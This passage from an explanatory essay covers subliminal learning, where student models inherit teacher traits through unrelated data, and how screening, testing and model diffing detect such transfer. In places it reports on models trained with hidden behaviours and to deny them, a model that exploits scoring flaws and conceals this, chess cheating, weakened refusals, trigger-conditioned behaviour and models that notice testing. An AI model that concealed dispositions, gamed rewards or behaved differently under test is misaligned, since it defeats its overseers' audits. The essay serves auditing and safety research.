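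For example, suppose the teacher and student each multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. Both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher's to (1, 2). On the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by 0.1 × 3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3). The inner product of this change with the teacher's is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, which is positive, as expected.

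If the student keeps training on this one input, its weights end up at (1.5, 1.5), where its output is also 3. They are now much closer to the teacher's weights than when it started, but the student hasn't learned that the second weight should be larger. It can also get worse on particular inputs. On (2, −1), the teacher and the student before training both output 0, but the trained student outputs 1.5.

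### Swapping the hidden units

In a model this simple, the student would move towards the teacher's weights from any starting point, because each weight can play only one role. That isn't true of networks with hidden units.

A toy network has one input, which is always 1, and two hidden units, each with a weight of 1. Its two outputs are a "number score", which is the first unit's value, and an "owl score", which is the first unit's value minus the second's. So the network starts with a number score of 1 and an owl score of 0.

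Training raises the teacher's owl score to 1 by changing its hidden weights to 1.5 and 0.5, which also happens to raise its number score to 1.5. The student trains only to match this number score. Suppose it adjusts only its hidden weights, while its output weights, which connect to the two scores, stay fixed. The outcome depends on those output weights.

| Student's connections | Hidden weights after training | Inner product with the teacher's change | Owl score after training |
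|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 1.5 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Units swapped for both scores | 1 and 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Units swapped for the number score only | 1 and 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The first student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls without training on any owl scores. The second is the same network as the first with its units listed in the opposite order, so it learns the same behaviour while its weights move away from the teacher's. The third gave the same scores as the others before training, but ends up with a preference against owls.

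Two networks with independent random starting weights differ in many connections like these. Matching the teacher's numbers may raise the owl score through some connections and lower it through others, so there is no reason to expect the trait to transfer overall. The third student's case also suggests that "behaviourally matched" base models may not always be enough for transfer, since models can behave alike and still respond differently to the same training.

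### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't specify how far the student moves, and it might not move at all. If the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for the chosen inputs, *Jd* is zero and the student has nothing to learn from those outputs.

It also covers only the first step, after which the student no longer has the weights it shared with the teacher. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured what happens over a full training run in the digit experiment. In 78% of steps, matching the spare outputs also pushed the student slightly towards classifying digits correctly. The average alignment between the two directions was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the researchers removed this component, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although it matched the spare outputs about as well as before. Most of the student's ability to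 classify digits had apparently built up from these small pushes over many steps.

The theorem is less useful for the owl experiment. The owl-loving teacher had a system prompt and not new weights, so *d* is zero and the theorem predicts nothing. (Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with teachers that they had fine-tuned.)

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent on all of a model's weights, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no effect in three open-weight language models when they trained all the weights. The effect did appear with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a block of 3,584 × 3,584 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 57,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. The effect also required an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for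 each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few very large weight updates obscured the signal. Other researchers did get the effect with plain gradient descent, according to Blank and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce that result.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. In one Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. They suggest that a student whose weights are all trained may match the teacher's numbers in some other way, such as by learning how often each digit occurs, instead of learning the preference.

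The effect can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. With Qwen's usual system prompt, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training.

"Artifact" seems too strong a word for the phenomenon as a whole, because the digit experiment doesn't use LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1 for customers. But the effect does appear fragile in open-weight language models. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time.

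### Where the signal is and what the student learns from it

Language models may link some numbers to animals by accident. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers, such as 087, more likely, and that training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues later found that traits still transfer when the student trains only on numbers without such a link.

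Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word, or here part of a number.) An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would continue a list the same way at most points, so the student's training data distinguishes them only at the rare points where they would choose differently. Leaving the divergence tokens out of training mostly removes the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

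This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a few unusual digits make a model name owls. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They measured the average change that a prompt about loving cats made to the teacher's activations, and used it as a vector. Adding the vector to a teacher without the prompt while it wrote its numbers let it pass on the trait, and removing the vector from a teacher with the prompt mostly prevented this. After training, the student's activations had shifted in much the same direction, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the trait.

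In this account, the vector makes the teacher talk about cats and also changes which numbers it picks, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes any talk of cats but leaves the altered number choices. The student can reproduce these choices by learning the vector, which makes it talk about cats too.

This would explain why the student needs the same base model as the teacher, since another model's vector for cats would affect its numbers differently. It also predicts which traits will transfer. Of the 16 animals tested, those whose vectors couldn't make Qwen name them, such as raccoons and giraffes, didn't transfer to students either.

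Hadley and Gultepe agree that the link between animals and numbers is accidental, and they tested this by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. If the link depended on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model. However, they ran only one version of this test, and they caution that noise may not drive the effect in the original models.

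Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. When they gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, the student learned to imitate the vector. When they used a system prompt, the student acquired an equally strong preference for the animal without learning such a vector. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe looked for a vector derived from requests like "Tell me about cats", and not for the change that the prompt itself caused. But they also trained a steering vector directly on the numbers from prompted teachers, and it didn't reliably pick up the preference. That result is harder to reconcile with the steering-vector account, unless their models differ from Blank and colleagues' in some important way.

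The choice of data also affects how strongly a trait is passed on. In an experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, students of a teacher with a preference for cats named cats 91% of the time after training on its lists of numbers, 63% after training on its responses to gibberish, and 34% after training on its answers to medical questions. Without this training, they named cats about 3% of the time. The researchers think random inputs activate more of the network and so expose more of what has changed in the teacher. Noise also worked better than real images in their digit experiment.

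### Skills, triggers and cheating

Naming an animal is a very simple trait that a system prompt can produce in seconds. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests harder traits. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that no model could have been trained on before. They then trained a student on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to everyday requests, after removing all digits and any words related to the task.

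The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for the best linear formula. A steering vector trained directly on the task did about as well as the student at first (39%). On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, however, the vector dropped to 11% and the student to 29%, so the student had learned more than a single vector could capture.

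However, it could learn this only from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the finished text learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model almost never did, but its predictions were useless.

An ability that the student already had in a weak form was easier to transfer. Qwen could count the letters in a list of words correctly 27% of the time, and a Qwen student reached 60% after training on ordinary text from a Qwen teacher that was good at the task. The same kind of training made almost no difference to Nemotron, a model from a different family, which scored 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 81%, so it could learn to count letters, but not from Qwen's unrelated text.

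Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and otherwise in English. Its students, trained only on its numbers, answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question contained a woman's name and never otherwise. They did almost as well with names that hadn't appeared in the teacher's training. So they had learned both the tendency to answer in French and the condition that triggers it, although their data contained no names and no French. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities needed 90,000 lists of numbers, while one that saw only the finished numbers needed millions and answered in French less often.

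Dubiński and colleagues also used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of other teachers.

### How much of a trait gets through

To compare such results, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, divide the change in the student by the change in the teacher:

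Transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

They used steering to weaken the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students on its answers to harmless questions. In the strongest case, steering raised a Qwen teacher's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60% and the control student with 6%, so the 54-point difference between the students was about 0.61 of the teacher's 88-point increase.

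Llama-2 behaved differently. When its teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, the student complied with only 5%, hardly more than the control's 2%. The ratio rose to between 0.25 and 0.32 only when the teacher complied with nearly everything.

These students trained on ordinary answers, which is more realistic than training on numbers but makes it harder to identify what carried the trait. A teacher that rarely refuses might also answer harmless questions in a noticeably more compliant tone. The researchers didn't train a student from another model family on the same answers, so some of the transfer may have come from cues a reader could have noticed.

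Lists of numbers rule this out better, but they pass on traits inefficiently. Existing demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which treats the student's task as recovering a signal from very noisy data.

### Transfer between model families

Some traits do pass between unrelated models, but apparently by other means. In *subliminal learning across models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 to answer everyday questions while expressing a love of Catholicism, Britain, New York, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers containing any of about a hundred giveaway patterns for each subject, then any that another model flagged as possibly positive about it. After training on the remaining answers, Qwen and OLMo models still named the subject as a favourite more often.

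The researchers don't consider this strictly subliminal, because the text was still associated with the subject. The answers in praise of New York kept recommending public transport as a solution to climate change, and those in praise of Stalin often used the phrase "forging ahead". The students' mistakes also suggest that the traits passed through the meaning of the text. Some students came to admire Lenin instead of Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism. Accidental links between numbers and names wouldn't be expected to produce mistakes so closely related to the original subject.

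Traits can also pass between model families through the choice of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with existing pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. A model scores each pair by how much more strongly it favours the better answer when a system prompt gives it a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Training on the high-scoring pairs made several different models more inclined to flatter. The scoring model wrote none of the answers and influenced the students only through which pairs they saw. Since several different models learned the trait, the pattern can't have been peculiar to one set of weights.

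### Starting weights as a common code

Cloud and colleagues trained two students on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, but only one student had the same base model as the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues did much the same with Qwen's text. In both cases, only the student that shared the teacher's base model acquired the trait. Shared starting weights therefore work like the shared genetic code in Vetsigian and colleagues' account of early cells.

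The comparison has limits. The cells' codes became more alike as they exchanged genes, but these experiments give no evidence that Qwen would become more like GPT-4.1 by training on its numbers. A genetic code is also only a table for reading genes, whereas starting weights contain most of what the student will ever know. The student of the owl-loving teacher already knew about owls, and the numbers only changed how much it favoured them. The student that learned to predict a random network is a better example of an innovation passing through the code, though it learned much less than its teacher.

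Subliminal learning also comes closer than ordinary distillation to Hull's condition for Lamarckian inheritance. The teacher's preference for owls came from its prompt and would have disappeared without it, since the teacher's weights never changed. Training turned this temporary state into a lasting preference in the student's weights. The student favours owls without a prompt, and a copy of it would inherit the preference.

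Gabora claimed that people inherit parts of a worldview through outputs that don't express them. If Bill had started to think like Ann about subjects she never mentioned, that would have been good evidence for this claim. The student does resemble its teacher in this way, and the controls show that the resemblance came from the teacher. But the student usually acquires one preference or skill, which is far from a worldview, and a different system prompt may be enough to hide that trait.

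People don't share starting weights in this sense. Human brains develop along similar lines, but even identical twins don't have matching connections between their neurons. We have no reason to think that Bill could learn to like owls by studying a list of numbers that Ann wrote while thinking about them. If he picks up attitudes that she never states, he probably gets them from her examples, her choice of words and what she treats as worth mentioning. An attentive listener could notice at least some of these cues. This is more like how Qwen learned to favour New York from Gemma's remarks about public transport.

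## Whether checks on outputs miss inherited dispositions

A listener can notice only the cues that come up, and the older cook's habit for handling late fish gives no cues when the delivery is on time. A student model might likewise inherit tendencies from its teacher that don't show up in its training data or its ordinary answers.

### A glass that nobody strikes

A glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Fragility is philosophers' standard example of a disposition. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes the disposition from its manifestation (shattering), the circumstances in which it manifests (being struck), and its causal basis (the properties of the glass that would make it shatter).

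The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do something in a certain condition if it would do it were that condition to arise. This seems to conflict with how people describe a well-packed glass, which wouldn't break if you struck the parcel but which most people would still call fragile. Some philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Others reply that the glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing.

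For a model, the circumstances are a kind of input, the manifestation is a kind of output, and the causal basis is the model's weights together with the design of the network. The weights fix the output probabilities for every possible input, so the model has its dispositions before anyone tests it.

Whether a test detects an inherited disposition can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues' student model mentioned wolves in almost every answer under the prompt used in its training, but hardly ever under Qwen's usual prompt. You could say that the usual prompt masks a preference for wolves, or that the student is disposed to favour wolves only under the training prompt. Either way, a test that uses only the usual prompt misses the behaviour.

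### An argument in three premises

The worry about inherited dispositions rests on three premises:

1. A student takes on some of its teacher's internal structure.
2. Some of that structure is the basis of dispositions whose triggers never occur in the data that passed between them.
3. Checks on outputs reveal only what happens in the conditions they sample.

If all three are true, a student can inherit a disposition that the checks miss. The argument is valid, but it establishes only that this is possible. Developers would also like to know how often it happens and to which students.

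An exact copy of a model satisfies the first two premises, since it has every disposition of the original and some of these survive further training. For a distilled model, both premises need evidence. The third premise covers two checks, screening the teacher's data and testing the student, and the evidence differs considerably between them.

### A student that didn't inherit Korean

The best evidence against the first premise comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability from a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They used standard unlearning methods to suppress its Korean and keep its English. The model stopped producing Korean, but the capability was still there, because a little further training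 on Korean text brought it back.

Next, a student with random starting weights learned to match the suppressed model's probabilities. When the researchers trained this student on Korean for up to 500 steps, it learned the language much more slowly than its teacher had relearned it, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. The results were similar for students of models whose multiplication and division had been suppressed. The best of those teachers still got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right, but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. A student can therefore learn to imitate a teacher's outputs without acquiring much of its hidden structure.

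Another of their experiments shows how much a student's starting weights matter. Two students imitated a model that had learned only English, until their outputs almost matched its outputs on both English and Korean text. One had started with random weights and the other with the weights of the bilingual model. When both were then trained on Korean, the first learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did, while the second learned it rapidly. Comparing the students' outputs before this extra training would hardly have distinguished them.

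Here matching outputs did conceal an inherited capability, but the student had got it from its starting weights and not from the teacher it imitated. Lee and colleagues also tried starting points in between, by mixing the suppressed model's weights with random noise:

*θ*(student) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(suppressed) + *αβN*

*N* is the noise and *β* sets its scale. At *α* = 0 the student is a copy of the suppressed model, and when *α* and *β* are both 1 it starts from scratch. When the researchers replaced more of the old weights, the student relearned Korean more slowly but also took longer to recover its English. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, while using 60–80% as much computation.

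They also tried a mild version (*α* = 0.25, with no noise, so the weights only shrank) on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, to suppress knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. This also slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge.

These results don't refute the first premise for every student. The distillation data included Korean text, so the students saw how a model behaves when it can't write Korean. Learning a language also takes much more training than acquiring a preference for owls, which only changes how a student uses what it already knows. The results agree with most of the work on subliminal learning, in which the students that acquired a trait shared their teacher's base model. The premise is most plausible for those students. A company that uses one version of a model to write training data for the next may well be training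 such a student.

### Triggers that the data never contained

The clearest support for the second premise comes from Dubiński and colleagues' student models, which inherited both a disposition to answer in French and its trigger, a woman's name in the question, from lists of numbers alone. However, the students answered in French in fewer than a quarter of the cases where the teacher was trained to do so.

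Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, looks like a more worrying example. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a teacher to agree with factual claims whether or not they were true. A student then learned from the teacher's probabilities, with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" left out of the training. Because the student might have become more agreeable in general, Madl measured how much its agreement with false claims rose and subtracted the rise for true claims. By this measure, the student acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Leaving out up to a thousand of the most telling words, along with similar ones, didn't remove it.

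But Madl points out that the prompts in the training data still contained factual claims. The student had therefore seen the circumstances that trigger sycophancy, even though the most obvious signs of sycophancy were missing. This means the experiment tests screening and doesn't support the second premise. The evidence for that premise comes mainly from simple triggers, such as a name in a question. A condition like "only when the delivery is late" might be harder to pass on through unrelated data because it is more complicated.

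### Screening the teacher's data

Subliminal learning shows that screening can fail even when people and other models read the data looking for the trait. Madl found a more ordinary failure with a teacher that favoured a brand. Although the student's training left out the brand's name, the student's probability of naming the brand rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level.

This happens because a language model computes the scores of related words in similar ways. If training makes "six", "eight" and "nine" more likely, "seven" becomes more likely too, even if the student never trains on it. Independently trained models tend to group words similarly, so this transfer doesn't need shared starting weights. A teacher based on the model Pythia passed on its favourite word about equally well to a student based on Pythia and to one based on RedPajama, a model that a different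 group had trained separately.

Developers can also screen data by trying to predict how it will change the student. Madl's method calculates the student's first training step and measures how closely its direction matches the change in the teacher's weights when the teacher acquired the trait. In the experiment where students learn digits from noise, this score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results. Madl had expected one type of noise to transfer little, but the score implied that students would classify 81.5% of digits correctly, and they classified 82.5% correctly.

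The same score was misleading for favourite words in language models. Students with a different base from the teacher's scored low, which should have meant the data was safe for them, but in all eight comparisons they acquired the preference at least as well as students with the teacher's base. For sycophancy, the score was only slightly positive. A developer who trusted the score because of the digit results would have been falsely reassured.

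Other methods examine the activations that the data produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait and when it doesn't. Developers can use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait, and could in principle look for the same pattern in a teacher's text before training on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes running the data through the student before training, summarising the activations, and adding this summary to the student's activations while it answers test questions. If the answers get worse, the data may be harmful. This could catch a signal that no reader would notice, but someone still has to decide which traits to measure and which test questions to ask.

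### Testing the student

In the subliminal learning experiments, filters on the training data missed preferences that a simple question to the student model revealed. A student might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal if it had been trained on data from a teacher model that favoured cats.

The check worked because the researchers knew what to ask. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, note that standard evaluations test only the capabilities and dispositions they were designed to test. Even a question about the right disposition can fail to reveal it if asked in the wrong form. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, trained student models on step-by-step reasoning about unrelated problems from a teacher model with a favorite animal. The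 students rarely named the animal when asked in the usual way, but did so more often when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning, as in their training.

Even thousands of random questions can miss a rarely triggered behaviour. If a trigger appears in one question out of 10,000, and the student responds to it 23.5% of the time, like the French-speaking students, someone who asks 5,000 ordinary questions has about an 89% chance of never seeing the behaviour. They would need to ask roughly 127,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that answers a million questions a day would produce it about 24 times a day.

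Tests can also produce false positives. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a student's probability of naming an animal can rise, fall or briefly spike during fine-tuning even if its teacher had no favourite. The probabilities fluctuated most for the animals that the model already named most often, with correlations of 0.83 for reasoning data and 0.87 for numbers. Testers therefore need a control like the one Cloud and colleagues used, a student whose teacher had no favourite.

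Testers can choose their questions instead of asking at random. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator could find hidden behaviours this way. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and then make ten guesses. The table gives its success rate with ordinary chat alone and with some of the extra tools the researchers provided.

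| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many fragments of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets it to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of its answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

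The most useful tools explored many conditions that the investigator wouldn't have thought of. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the helper model got the tested model to write the user's side of conversations, the tested model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator could then test how it treated them. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

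This supports the third premise in practice, since the investigator missed most behaviours when it relied on chatting, even though it had been told there was something to find. The figures may understate how often chatting would reveal dispositions that a student inherits by accident, because such a student has not been trained to hide them. A more capable investigator might also find more.

The success rate depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Half of the models had learned theirs from conversations in which a version of Claude acted it out, a kind of distillation, and the other half from documents that described it. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

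Human investigators have had some success too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this, then challenged teams to investigate it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the objective. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues describe the task as uncovering 52 biases in the scoring, and add that some auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

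Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not be typical.

### Comparing two models

If testers don't know what to ask, they can look for whatever has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines model diffing as looking for differences between two models' features or circuits. Some versions compare only outputs. Testers of a distilled student would naturally compare it with the same model before distillation.

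Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same random web pages and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They translated the average difference into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever training had changed. An AI investigator that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but not the results. One of the models was a student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the investigator identified that preference without asking the student any questions.

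That's an impressive result for a trait that left no readable sign in the data. But most of the 33 models had trained on a single subject, which seems to leave an unusually strong trace. If every example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards cakes, even on a web page about football. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the level for naming the main subject. Ordinary training for conversation left little or no detectable trace. A student that learns from a wide range of its teacher's answers may be closer to these harder cases than to the 33 models.

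Kocher and colleagues' method needs only the models' outputs. It compares the scores that two models give to every possible next word in random text, and lists the words whose scores rise most consistently. A model that has learned about baking may give "cake" a higher score everywhere, even if it never writes the word. In tests on models with planted biases, the method found more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. It also worked better than Minder and colleagues' method at every tested ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data, up to two to one.

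This weakens the third premise somewhat. A check on outputs samples only some conditions, but a disposition can leave traces outside the conditions that trigger it, and full probabilities show traces that finished text doesn't. Most of the biases still went unnoticed, however, and outsiders can't get those probabilities from a company that offers only finished text.

Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the changes to a student's weights. They assume that a teacher's trait affects all the data it writes in much the same way, while the skills that the data teaches vary from task to task. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several of the teacher's datasets and compute

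*u* = *S*⁻¹*m*

where *m* is the average change in the weights and *S* records how the changes vary between datasets. The vector *u* then points roughly in the direction of the trait.

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6. The two don't vary together here, so the formula divides each average by its variance, which gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill.

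In students trained on ten kinds of data from teachers with a preference for an animal, removing this direction removed the preference and left task performance almost unchanged. Exaggerating the direction made students mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a developer could discover the trait without having guessed it. However, the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and someone has to interpret it. Egan and colleagues haven't yet tested it on traits that depend on a trigger.

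Comparing two models is harder if they have different designs, as a teacher and its student often do. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to describe the activations of two such models with a common set of features, while reserving some features for each model alone. The program found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one in Meta's Llama that controls claims of American superiority. In an artificial test where they knew the real differences, their method found more of them than earlier versions did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. They consider this worthwhile for safety work, where missing a problem is worse than investigating a false alarm.

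In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. Tools that read or change activations helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the investigator slightly worse at auditing the models with the strongest training against confessing. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model describing the differences between two models did about as well as a method based on their internal features. Looking inside a student is worthwhile, but on this evidence it isn't a reliable way to find what behavioural tests miss.

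### Goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread across several of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, a reward meant to encourage a playful style had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

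Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some of the rewarded answers became fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures even more than its predecessor.

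GPT-5.5 very probably picked up some of the habit from generated text, but OpenAI doesn't say how much. The company removed the reward and filtered the data only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so the reward may also have contributed directly. The habit was visible in the text rather than subliminal, and anyone who knew to look for goblins could have found them with a text search. Once OpenAI knew, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

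OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins by GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that lets users remove it. The instruction changes what the model does without changing its weights, much as packing keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile.

People noticed this habit because it spread beyond the narrow conditions that produced it. Users complained that the model had become oddly familiar in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's staff kept seeing goblins in its replies at work. If the goblins had appeared only in reply to a rare kind of question, there might have been too few complaints for anyone to investigate.
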